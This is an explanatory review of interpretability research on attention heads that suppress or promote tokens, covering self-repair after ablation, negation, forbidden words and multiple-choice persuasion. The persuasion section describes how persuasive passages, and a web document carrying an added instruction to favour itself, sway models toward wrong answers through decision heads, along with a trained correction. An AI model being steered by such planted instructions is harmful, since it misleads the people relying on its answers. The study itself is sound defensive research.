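The method is better at showing that a head has several jobs than that it has only one. Ten features are a small sample, and those related to a head's main job can fill the list, leaving out its other jobs. The count also depends on how broadly a job is defined. For instance, all ten features of L5H10 track what a text is about, but Kissane and colleagues counted it among the heads with several jobs because the topics were unrelated. L10H7 suppresses thousands of unrelated words, which counts as one job only because a single rule covers them.

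Kissane and colleagues found that some of the layer 10 features strongly lower the logit of a token already in the context. Earlier occurrences of the token activate these features, and L10H7 contributes most to them. This is evidence for copy suppression from a different method, though the autoencoders may not capture it completely. When the researchers replaced the output of late attention layers with the autoencoders' reconstruction, the logit difference in the indirect object task increased. They suspect the reconstruction lost some of what the negative heads write, but they didn't test this.

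A head can also promote some tokens and suppress others within a single task. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies questions with several right answers, where the model has to recall every answer without repeating any. Most heads did a moderate amount of both promotion and suppression, and the heads that promoted tokens more often also tended to suppress them more often.

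## What happens when such a head is removed?

If a head adds 3 to the logit difference between the right answer and its rival, one might expect the difference to fall by 3 without it. The actual fall is often smaller, because later components read the residual stream and respond to the missing contribution. Researchers call this self-repair:

self-repair = direct effect removed − fall in the final logit difference

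Suppose a promoting head adds 3 to a token's logit, a negative head subtracts 1.5, and the rest of the model adds 2. If the promoting head is removed, the negative head has less to suppress and subtracts only 0.5, while a backup head that had contributed nothing now adds 1.

| | Intact model | Promoter removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting head | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Negative head | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
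| Backup head | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Rest of the model | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Logit difference | 3.5 | 2.5 | −1 |

The self-repair is 3 − 1 = 2, and each of the two responding heads supplies half of it. If we measured only the effect of ablation, the promoter would seem to contribute 1, a third of what it writes.

In a more extreme, real case, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three Name Movers from GPT-2 small. The logit difference between the two names, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28.

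### Negative heads and backup heads

McDougall and colleagues measured how each later head's contribution in GPT-2 small changed when they removed the Name Movers. The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied 39% of the self-repair, because they have less to suppress when nothing predicts "Mary" any more. The backup heads, which contribute little while the Name Movers work, start copying the name when the Name Movers are removed.

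| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| When Name Movers predict a name | Attend to it more | Attend to it less |
| Effect of attending to the name | Lower its logit | Raise its logit |
| When the Name Movers are gone | Suppress it less | Copy it more |

The weights show the same contrast. For 141 names, McDougall and colleagues combined a Name Mover's OV circuit with a later head's QK circuit to see which name the later head would attend to after the Name Mover had copied one. The negative heads tended to attend to the copied name, while the backup heads tended to avoid it.

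It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues took the change that the ablation causes in the Name Movers' output and fed parts of it into the later heads' queries. For most backup heads, leaving out the part along the right name's unembedding direction made little difference. In another test, they added growing multiples of the part of L9H9's output along that direction to the queries. The negative heads attended increasingly to the name, but the backup heads showed no matching decline. Something else in the Name Movers' output must therefore reduce the backup heads' attention to the name, but they could not identify it.

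*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar difference in Pythia-410M. The experimenters removed, one at a time, ten retrieval heads, which bring information from the context into the answer. The backup response grew, and copy suppression fell almost to zero. They then kept the retrieval heads but blocked their direct contribution to selected later heads. The suppressing heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly changed. So the backup heads in that model seem to depend on the retrieval heads through a less direct route.

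### How L11H10 compensates for L10H7

Self-repair can also restore suppression. Suppose L10H7 adds −1.5 to a logit difference and L11H10 adds −0.5. Without L10H7, the predicted token reaches L11H10 at full strength, so L11H10 suppresses it more and adds −1. The logit difference then rises by 1 instead of 1.5. By the formula, the self-repair is −1.5 − (−1) = −0.5, which is negative because it replaces lost suppression.

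McDougall and colleagues ablated L10H7's indirect paths while leaving its direct path to the logits intact. The loss rose about twice as much when they also ablated the path to L11H10 as when they left that path intact. Without that path, L11H10's input no longer reflects the suppression L10H7 has already done, so the two heads together suppress the same token too much. But the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions barely differed between the two ablations, which surprised the researchers.

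### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model, a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and resample-ablated whole attention layers.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than its direct effect would suggest. They had expected at least as much damage, since ablation might also break later computations. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

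The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, also lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that token was removed. These two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where the response was strongest. At layer 23, a linear fit to the removed direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response. When an earlier layer was removed, later attention layers did more of the repair, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from the MLPs.

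Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 small learned to have backups because its training used dropout. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would reward models that can do without it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for the Name Mover L9H9 grew as GPT-2 small received extra training on the indirect object task, perhaps because more heads became backups.

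### Single heads on ordinary text

Because ablating a whole layer is a drastic change and factual prompts are a narrow test, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models of up to 7 billion parameters. They measured the mean-centred logit of the correct next token.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads with large direct effects, such as L20H14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted the damage from ablating the head.

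Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no later head or MLP reads their output. Only the final normalisation is left to respond. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter. The scale σ then shrinks to a smaller value σ′, and dividing by σ′ enlarges everything that remains. If the replacement output has no direct effect of its own, then:

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × original logit − (σ/σ′) × direct effect

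If the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and σ is only 2% larger than σ′, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. It falls by 0.19 less than the direct effect, even though no other head or neuron changes its output.

How often the normalisation scale shrinks when a head is removed depends on the kind of ablation. For L11H2 in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens on which the head had the largest direct effect. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, the normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda consider this figure rough because they had to cap each token's share between 0% and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

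Part of the remaining repair came from a few neurons in the late MLPs. Like the negative heads, these neurons normally suppress the token that the head promotes, and they suppress it less when the head is gone. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of L30H8 in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons that respond vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens where L10H11 was repaired most.

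### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components credited with "repair" were already pushing against the removed signal, and that ablation merely releases them. The alternative, suggested by the word "repair", is that these components detect damage and respond to it. A single ablation can't distinguish the two accounts, so the researchers varied the signal in steps. A component that switches on should stay flat until the signal has weakened enough and then jump, while one that always pushes back should change in proportion to the signal.

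Ahmad and colleagues gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters true and false statements to judge. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. They weakened, removed and reversed these neurons' true-or-false signal and tracked 81 later components, mostly far smaller than a head. For 68 of them, the contribution changed reliably with the signal, and 52 of these worked against it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven worked against the signal.

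This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but a straight line doesn't show that a component was suppressing anything beforehand. A backup head that contributes 0 with the signal at full strength, 0.5 at half strength and 1 with no signal would fit the rule perfectly and have a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues would therefore call it a counterweight, even though it does nothing in the intact model. The rule holds for both released suppression and backup copying.

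They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30% is compatible with this because it is a share of the removed head's direct effect and comes from ablating whole heads on ordinary text.

Some counteraction occurs without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly oppose the previous layer's output. The next layer opposed the output more when they doubled it, and could write in the output's direction when they removed it, as a backup would. They caution that such extreme changes don't occur in normal use and that the backup-like response may have a separate cause. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern of opposition between adjacent layers, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

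Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job and that whichever does it first leaves a sign that the job is done. Evidence for this comes from the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which sometimes copy names on ordinary text without any ablation. They also start copying in the indirect object task when they receive the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. However, other heads don't seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token and induction heads, which counts against the idea, although Rushing and Nanda describe this only as an impression.

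### Consequences for ablation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the general point that a change after an intervention reflects both the targeted part and the response of the rest of the system. A small effect under ablation is therefore poor evidence that a head does little. Comparing that effect with the head's direct logit attribution can show when ablation understates the head's contribution.

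Rushing and Nanda think repair is often tolerable when the aim is only to find the important heads. A few heads usually matter far more than the others, so they still stand out after partial repair. The risk of missing a head is greater for borderline heads and on narrow tasks, where repair can be nearly complete, as with the Name Movers. To limit artificial repair, Rushing and Nanda advise freezing the normalisation scale, using path patching or avoiding zero ablation.

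Backup heads are hard to find because removing one from the intact model may change nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the Name Movers already removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. Given a random pair of one known backup head and one other head, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time. The best standard score computed on the intact model did so 67% of the time. When they instead first removed three other heads, whose removal did similar damage to the model, the figure dropped to 40%, so the method doesn't just pick heads that react to any disturbance. However, it requires knowing which heads to remove first.

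A circuit search drops negative heads if it keeps only components that help the right answer. In the example at the start of this section, it would keep everything except the negative head. The resulting circuit has a logit difference of 5 instead of 3.5, and removing the promoter lowers it by 3 instead of 1. The circuit therefore overstates both the model's confidence and the effect of removing the promoter. A search that ranks components by the size of their effect, regardless of sign, can keep the negative heads.

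Some surprising ablation results don't involve self-repair. In an informal experiment from 2026, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat had to name the one fruit missing from a count of four. The answer was "Mango" on the clean prompt and "Orange" on the corrupted one. Zeroing all the attention heads in layer 12 left 92.6% of the logit difference on the clean prompt, so the layer's attention seemed almost unnecessary. On the corrupted prompt, the same ablation moved the difference between "Mango" and "Orange" from −10.72 to +0.08, eliminating the model's preference for "Orange".

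The experimenter concluded that other parts of the model duplicate the layer's work on the clean prompt, but simple addition could produce the same ablation results. If the layer's attention adds 0.7 on the clean prompt and −10.8 on the corrupted one, removing it will have little effect on the clean prompt and a large effect on the corrupted one, even if no other component compensates. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs models without self-repair in which patching any one of several components flips the decision, while ablating any one of them does not. To tell whether Qwen compensates, one would have to check whether later components contribute more to "Mango" on the clean prompt once the layer's attention is removed.

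## How do heads settle which of two answers is given?

A model sometimes has to withhold a token it would otherwise produce, for example because the prompt contradicts a fact, forbids a word, asks for a further answer or contains a "not". Several answers then have support inside the model, and heads can affect which one it gives in several ways. They can lower one answer's logit directly, as in copy suppression. They can also change what a promoting head attends to, as the S-Inhibition Heads do in the sentences about Mary and John. Or a head that normally promotes an answer can promote it less.

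### A known fact against a false statement

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from its training. The researchers built 10,000 prompts for each model from CounterFact, a collection of facts paired with false alternatives, using only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement.

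GPT-2 small gave the copied false answer a higher probability than the true one in 96% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%.

Direct logit attribution in GPT-2 small showed that L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, the Name Movers from Wang and colleagues' circuit, were among the heads that most strongly promoted "Google". The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, opposed it, providing 33% and 37% of the heads' total contribution in that direction.

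L10H7 and L11H10 favour the fact by suppressing "Google" rather than promoting "Apple". They attended mainly to "Google", even though the early layers already hold some information about "Apple" at the "iPhone" position. They lowered the logit of "Google" more than any other heads did, and added less to "Apple" than the average head in their layers.

Ortu and colleagues then strengthened these two heads by multiplying each one's attention weight from the last position to "Google" by 5, leaving the other weights unchanged. This multiplies what the head writes from the "Google" position by 5. The share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%, although only two of the 33,264 attention weights that GPT-2 small computes for a prompt were changed. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three of 270,848 weights, in L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8, raised the share from 30% to 50%.

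These heads have a much larger effect when the intervention amplifies them than they normally do. Removing both heads from GPT-2 small lowered the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, so in the unmodified model they determine the answer in only a few cases in a hundred. The multiplication also raises any attention weight above 0.2 to more than 1, which never happens in normal use because a softmax cannot produce values above 1.

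In July 2025, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* repeated the experiment and confirmed the main result. For GPT-2 small, it gave these figures:

| Attention weight multiplied by | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of factual answers | 0.7% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 50.3% | 52.7% | 0.7% |

At 100, the model mostly gives neither answer. The follow-up also strengthened random heads in the same layers by a factor of up to 10, a control that the original study lacked. The model still mostly repeated the false statement, so the effect is specific to the two negative heads.

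These heads suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true, as McDougall and colleagues' account of L10H7 predicts. The experimenters tested this by replacing the false statement with the true one, so that the prompt read "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppressed only false statements, strengthening them would not have lowered accuracy. Instead, GPT-2 small's share of correct answers fell below 90% with a multiplier of 5 and below 70% with 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at 10, and often continued with "the" or "also".

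A factual answer does not always come from memory. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject of the sentence contained the right answer, as "Apple Watch" would. With a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 small gave the factual answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others, where it gave neither answer 45% of the time. Once "Google" is suppressed, the model can often copy "Apple" from the subject. The Pythia-6.9B results are better evidence of recall, because the subject contained the answer in only 29% of the prompts, and in the rest the intervention still raised the share of factual answers from about 30% to about 40%.

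The balance also depends on wording. When the first sentence was changed to "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." and the second stayed the same, GPT-2 small gave the fact 22% of the time without intervention and 77% with a multiplier of 5. The experimenters suggest that the model copies less when the two sentences have different structures. The original 4% therefore reflects the repeated sentence as much as the strength of the model's knowledge.

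Averages over all prompts can hide heads that matter for particular topics. In Pythia-6.9B, L18H10 and L24H5 had almost no average effect on the balance between the two answers, but each favoured the false answer for some categories, such as places or organisations, and the factual answer for others. Both studies cover only these two models and facts from a few domains, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends.

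### A forbidden word

*Forbidden Facts* studied prompts that, unlike those about the iPhone, forbid a particular word. Each prompt included instructions for Llama-2-7B-chat to answer truthfully in a single word without using the forbidden one, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The instructions conflict if the forbidden word is "California", but not if it is "Florida" or "floor".

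Forbidding the right answer reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. This average overstates how reliably the prohibition works, because the experimenters kept only facts for which the factor was at least 100.

To find the source of the drop, they split the final residual stream at the last position into 1,057 components: the token's starting vector, the outputs of 1,024 heads and the outputs of 32 MLPs. They then tested each component as follows:

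1. Run the model once with "California" forbidden and once with another word forbidden.
2. Take the sum of all components from the second run and replace one component with its output from the first.
3. Apply the final normalisation and the unembedding to the new sum.
4. Measure the change in the log-odds of "California", log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability.

If every other logit stays fixed, the change in log-odds equals the change in the logit of "California". The replacement cannot affect any later component, so the test measures only direct effects.

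The experimenters ranked the components by average score and replaced them cumulatively, starting with the strongest suppressors. Replacing the top 35 (28 heads and seven MLPs) lowered the right answer as much as replacing all 1,057. The 13B and 70B versions of the model needed 36 and 34 components, although they have many more in total. The other 1,022 components in the smallest model include heads that raise the forbidden word, but their effects together add up to roughly zero.

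The strongest suppressing heads broadly resemble L10H7. The top ten put an average of 19.64% of their attention on the forbidden word, compared with 0.86% for the remaining heads. Their OV circuits also tend to suppress whatever token they attend to. The average amount by which a head's OV circuit raises the token it attends to, relative to other tokens, was −1.22 for the top ten and +0.12 for the others.

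Individual heads vary much more than these averages suggest:

| Head | Among the 35? | Attention to the forbidden word | OV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L18H9 | Yes | 57.1% | −2.5 |
| L31H27 | Yes | 0.04% | −0.4 |
| L19H13 | No | More than L31H27 | More negative than L31H27 |

L31H27 gives the forbidden word an attention weight of only 0.0004, so it can hardly be reading the word itself and must depend on information at other positions. L19H13 looks more like a suppressor by both measures, but its effect is too small for it to be among the 35. One therefore can't identify the suppressing heads from their attention and OV circuits alone.

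The heads' attention is also hard to explain. The top heads attended more to the forbidden word when it was the right answer than when it wasn't, which fits copy suppression, where a head attends to a word because earlier layers predict it. For L18H9, though, the experimenters combined the query from a run that forbade the right answer with keys from a run that forbade a different word. The head's attention to the different word closely tracked its usual attention to the right answer, whereas a head like L10H7 would need the predicted and attended words to match. L18H9's attention was much weaker without the contribution of earlier layers, so it may respond partly to information those layers add to the forbidden word, whatever the word is.

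The experimenters could not fully work out what determines where any of these heads attends. Their test also leaves out all indirect effects, including those of the heads that carry the instruction from the start of the prompt to the suppressor heads.

The model's replacement answers are what we would expect if the heads suppress the right answer and its variants but leave the ranking of the other words alone. Suppose the model's most likely answers are "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", in that order. When the prompt forbids "Football", the model reliably answers "Tennis".

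### Questions with several right answers

A model writing a list also has to avoid certain words, though no instruction names them. For example, if it has to list three cities in France and has already written "Paris" and "Lyon", it must recall a third city without repeating either.

A model that has already named "Paris" and "Lyon" could avoid repeating them in two ways. Some heads could steer the promoting heads away from both cities, much as the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers, so that the model doesn't promote them again. Or the model could promote every city it associates with France and then suppress the ones it has already named.

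*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* found evidence for the second method in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The models had to list three cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. Direct logit attribution showed that the MLPs raised the logits of all three answers from the middle layers onwards, including those already listed. From about layer 28 of 32, both attention and the MLPs lowered the logits of answers already given.

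These totals don't show which words in the prompt are responsible, so the researchers, Yan and Jia, introduced the Token Lens. It takes one attention layer and keeps only what its heads read from chosen positions, such as the tokens of "Paris". For a set of positions T, it gives:

Token Lens(T) = W_U norm(Σ_h Σ_{j in T} α_{h,j} W_{O,h} v_{h,j})

Here h runs over the heads in the layer, α_{h,j} is the head's attention weight on position j, v_{h,j} is its value vector at that position and W_{O,h} is its output matrix. The normalisation uses the scale of the final residual stream, as in direct logit attribution. Suppose two heads attend to "Paris" with weights of 0.5 and 0.2. With a weight of 1, the first would change the logit of "Paris" by −2 and the second by +1. The Token Lens then gives 0.5 × (−2) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.8, so attention to "Paris" suppresses "Paris" in that layer.

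MLPs have no attention weights, so the Token Lens doesn't apply to them, and Yan and Jia used attention knockout instead. They set the attention from the last position to the chosen tokens to zero in every head and every layer, then compared each MLP's output with its output in the normal run. If an MLP normally lowers the logit of "Paris" by 1 but raises it by 0.5 when the last position can't attend to "Paris", the difference is −1.5, which means that attending to "Paris" led the MLP to suppress "Paris" as an answer.

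The two methods gave this division of labour:

| Words in the prompt | What attention to them does | How MLPs use them |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("France") | Raises "France" in the middle layers and lowers it in late ones | Raise all the cities, and lower "France" in late layers |
| Answers already given ("Paris", "Lyon") | Lowers those answers in late layers | Lower those answers further, and raise the new one |

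Attention brings information about "France" to the last position, where mainly the MLPs use it to promote city names. In the late layers, attention suppresses the answers already given, and the MLPs strengthen this suppression. Unexpectedly, the MLPs also use the earlier answers, "Paris" and "Lyon", to promote the next city. Yan and Jia suggest that the model reuses what it computed when it produced those answers.

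Yan and Jia confirmed in separate experiments that both the subject and the earlier answers matter. They added noise to one or the other, then restored the activations of attention or MLP layers at particular positions. Restoring the most important activations raised the probability of the next answer by about 0.55. The test shows how much these activations matter, but not whether the model uses them to promote or suppress answers.

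The knockouts are harder to interpret because blocking attention in every layer also changes the input to all later components. Part of the difference in an MLP's output may therefore be a response to the disturbance. For instance, when Yan and Jia blocked attention from the last position to itself, the late MLPs raised all three answers more than usual. This looks like the self-repair that follows the removal of a promoting head.

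Most heads in Yan and Jia's study both promoted and suppressed words. For each question, they measured each head's contribution to four words, the subject and the three answers. They counted a head as promoting if its contribution to any of these words was more than one standard deviation above the average for its layer, and as suppressing if any contribution was more than one standard deviation below that average.

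This measure can exaggerate the overlap. A head that copies "France" and lowers "Paris" counts as doing both, even if it never promotes an answer. A head that writes unusually long vectors will also pass both thresholds more often, regardless of its function. Yan and Jia conclude only that recall and suppression "may not be independent".

The study covers only questions for which the model got all three answers right, so it can't explain why a model sometimes repeats an answer. Llama got all three right for 73% of the questions about countries, but only 13% of those about artists and 14% of those about actors.

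### Negation

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, from October 2026, focuses on repeated answers. It asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?", then negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any other city would be correct. When the models had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

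The experimenters mainly studied the mechanism in Gemma 3 12B. They first traced how the word "not" affects the last position, where the model forms its answer. Little of the effect is direct; most of it passes through other words, especially phrases such as "the capital of". It shifts the residual stream at the last position in a similar direction whatever the question. Subtracting this shared direction around layer 25 restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The direction therefore seems to be a general signal of negation that later components have to turn into a particular city.

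When Gemma answers a negated question correctly, three things change in those later layers. Some heads, including L31H13, attend less to "Spain" and so add less to the logit of "Madrid". Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and raise the logits of cities in general. Certain MLP neurons raise the logits of particular cities, such as "Paris".

To test these heads and neurons, the experimenters restored the highest-ranked ones to the values they had without the negation. Restoring either the heads or the neurons changed the model's preference between the answers more than restoring random ones did, so both contribute.

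L31H13 lowers the score of "Madrid" in the negated run by promoting it less, whereas L10H7 suppresses a repeated name. Suppose a head adds 10 to the logit of "Madrid" for each unit of attention on "Spain". If its attention falls from 0.36 to 0.09 in the negated run, its contribution falls from 3.6 to 0.9. This lowers the logit by 2.7, and restoring the head's original output would raise it again. The head still promotes "Madrid", because removing it from the negated run would lower the logit by another 0.9. Removing a suppressing head would raise the logit.

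Weaker retrieval can lower "Madrid" by at most 3.6, the amount this head contributed, because an attention weight can't fall below zero. If other components add 5 to "Madrid", weaker retrieval would leave that 5 in place, but a suppressing head could cancel it by writing in the opposite direction.

This could explain why confident answers are hard to avoid. L31H13's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% on average when Gemma succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated its answer. In the example, the head would still add 1.7 to "Madrid" in the failed cases, about twice as much as in the successful ones.

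However, the heads' remaining contribution is only a small part of the problem. The experimenters took cases in which Gemma repeated its answer and removed everything the selected heads read from words such as "Spain". Gemma still repeated its answer in 94.9% of them. Doubling the selected neurons' response to the negation instead reduced this to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%. Most of the support for the original answer must therefore come from elsewhere, although changing the neurons overturned it more often than changing the heads did.

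The neurons also cause failures, because they tend to favour the same few candidates within a category whatever the original answer was. If they favour "Paris" among capitals, they help the model answer "What is not the capital of Spain?" but push it towards the wrong answer to "What is not the capital of France?". In one comparison, Gemma changed its answer in 53.2% of cases when the original answer differed from its most common answer under negation, and in 34.2% when the two were the same.

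*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes failures mainly to attention in late layers that takes a shortcut and overrides the model's handling of negation. The two accounts are compatible, since such attention could supply some of the remaining support for "Madrid".

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* may also have missed some heads, because it ranked them by how much their attention weights changed. A head that attends to the same words but produces a different output would rank low.

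The experimenters used their diagnosis to retrain Gemma, with a method that requires a larger shift when confidence in the original answer was higher. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training and from 47% to 85% on others. This is only weak support for the diagnosis, because ordinary fine-tuning raised the shares just as much. The new method had the advantage of keeping the answers varied, while ordinary fine-tuning led the model to reuse a small set of alternatives.

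### Persuasive text

A model can also switch away from a right answer without any head suppressing it. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave four-option multiple-choice questions to models from four open families (Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3). They put either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for one of the wrong answers before the options. They kept the questions for which the passage changed the model's answer from the right one to the wrong one the passage supported.

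They then patched the output of each head and MLP from the neutral run into the persuasive run. Most patches had almost no effect, but patching a few heads in the middle layers, which they call decision heads, restored much of the correct option's probability. In Llama-3, patching L17H24 alone raised this probability by 47.28 percentage points on average.

A decision head copies the option it attends to. Its outputs fall into four clusters, one for each option, and successful persuasion moves the output from one cluster to another. Sun and colleagues tested whether the persuasive passage changes where the head attends or what it reads there. They patched only L17H24's attention weights and kept the value vectors from the persuasive run. This raised the right option's probability by 42.10 points, nearly nine tenths of the effect of patching the whole output. Persuasion therefore acts mainly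 through the head's QK circuit, which determines where it attends.

Because a head's attention weights sum to 1, moving attention from one option to another promotes the second and reduces support for the first. Suppose a head adds 5 to an option's logit for each unit of attention, and gives the right option a weight of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.1. It adds 4 to the right option's logit and 0.5 to the wrong one's, a difference of 3.5. If persuasion swaps the two weights, the difference becomes −3.5, a shift of 7 logits, even though the head still adds to both logits.

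Sun and colleagues traced the swap to a single direction in the residual stream at the options' positions. The further an option's vector points in this direction, the more the decision heads attend to that option. When they added the direction to the keys of one option, the models chose that option more often. Adding random vectors, or adding the direction to the values instead, had almost no effect.

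Heads in earlier layers change this direction at the options. They attend to keywords in the persuasive passage, such as "Nigeria" when the passage argues for that answer. To test whether these heads act through the decision heads, the researchers patched the earlier layers while holding the decision heads' attention fixed. The answer then changed much less. The S-Inhibition Heads affect the Name Movers in the same indirect way, but here the effect leads the model to the wrong answer.

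The researchers found a similar pattern in a task where the model had to choose the best of four web documents, one of which contained an added instruction to favour it. They also trained a small correction to the decision heads' keys. On new questions with persuasive passages, it raised accuracy by 12 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model, and left about 95% of the answers to neutral prompts unchanged. Reversing the correction lowered accuracy by 31 to 42 points, while training a correction for random heads in the same layers made almost no difference.

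Multiple-choice questions suit this mechanism especially well because every possible answer is already in the prompt, and choosing one can amount to attending to it. When a model answers in its own words, the right answer may not appear in the prompt, in which case a decision head would have nothing to copy. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the same heads matter there. Their patching experiments also include only questions on which persuasion succeeded, so they explain more about how a model gives in than about how it resists.

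## Do heads suppress in early layers and amplify in middle ones?

The best-understood suppressing heads are in late layers. L10H7 is in the eleventh of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, and starting at about layer 28 of 32, the models in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* suppress answers they have already listed. But a preprint from October 2025 describes heads in the first layer that suppress correct answers. If early heads generally suppressed tokens and middle ones amplified them, one could guess what a head does from its layer alone.

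### Suppressors in the first layer

*Layer-0 Suppressors Ground Hallucination Inevitability* (2025) reports that three heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Medium, L0H2, L0H4 and L0H7, make the model hedge when it is uncertain. On prompts about facts, negation, counterfactuals and logic, removing these heads raised the logit difference in favour of the factual answer by 0.40 to 0.85, which multiplies its odds against the rival answer by 1.5 to 2.3. The model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.122 to 0.091. The effect exceeded the 99th percentile for random heads. In Mistral-7B, two first-layer heads, L0H22 and L0H23, seem to play a similar role.

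A single independent researcher wrote the preprint, which has not been peer reviewed. No replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.

Even if the numbers are correct, they don't show that these heads directly lower the correct answer's logit. Removing a first-layer head in GPT-2 Medium can change the outputs of the 23 layers after it, so the head's effect on the logits is likely to be mostly indirect, unlike that of L10H7.

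The preprint's own path patching supports the same conclusion. About 67% of L0H2's effect runs through the residual stream at layer 11, halfway up the network. This doesn't show that the suppression happens at layer 11, because patching the whole stream there also carries over whatever layers 1 to 10 wrote in response to L0H2.

Removing the heads also seems to lower the entropy of the model's predictions by 2.4 to 3.8 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). For comparison, GPT-2 small's average loss on web text is about 3 nats, and a well-calibrated model's average entropy is about equal to its average loss. A change of that size suggests that removing the heads changes the whole prediction, far beyond a few tokens.

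Setting a head's output to zero is especially disruptive in the first layer, where the residual stream holds only the token's own vector, its position and what the first heads add, so each head makes up a large part of it. Later layers seem to identify each token mainly from the first MLP's output, at least in GPT-2 small, so disturbing that MLP's input can affect the whole network. Comparing the heads with others in the same layer helps account for this, but the evidence would be more convincing if mean or resample ablation also improved the answers.

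Other early heads, such as the previous-token heads that induction heads depend on, help promote tokens. Early heads therefore don't all affect tokens in the same direction.

### Heads that rule out digits

The clearest case of suppression in the middle layers comes from a model that only solves Sudoku puzzles. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer, with eight heads per layer, on the steps of a solving program. It solves 97.5% of new puzzles. Each of its 729 main tokens stands for one digit in one cell, so one can read off the score of every possible move.

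Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one part of the grid, such as a block of three columns. Kniazev and Fijalkow used direct logit attribution to compare what such a head writes when a digit is already in a column and when it isn't. If the column already contains a 7, the head suppresses 7 by lowering its logit in all of the column's cells. If the 7 is still missing, the same head promotes it by raising its logit there.

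Kniazev and Fijalkow then replaced the outputs of three heads with their averages over 1,280 puzzles and measured the logits of illegal moves, which repeat a digit in the same row, column or box. They count layers and heads from one, so L4H6 is the sixth head of the fourth layer.

| Head | Its region | Change for illegal moves in its region | Change in a comparable region elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
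| L4H6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
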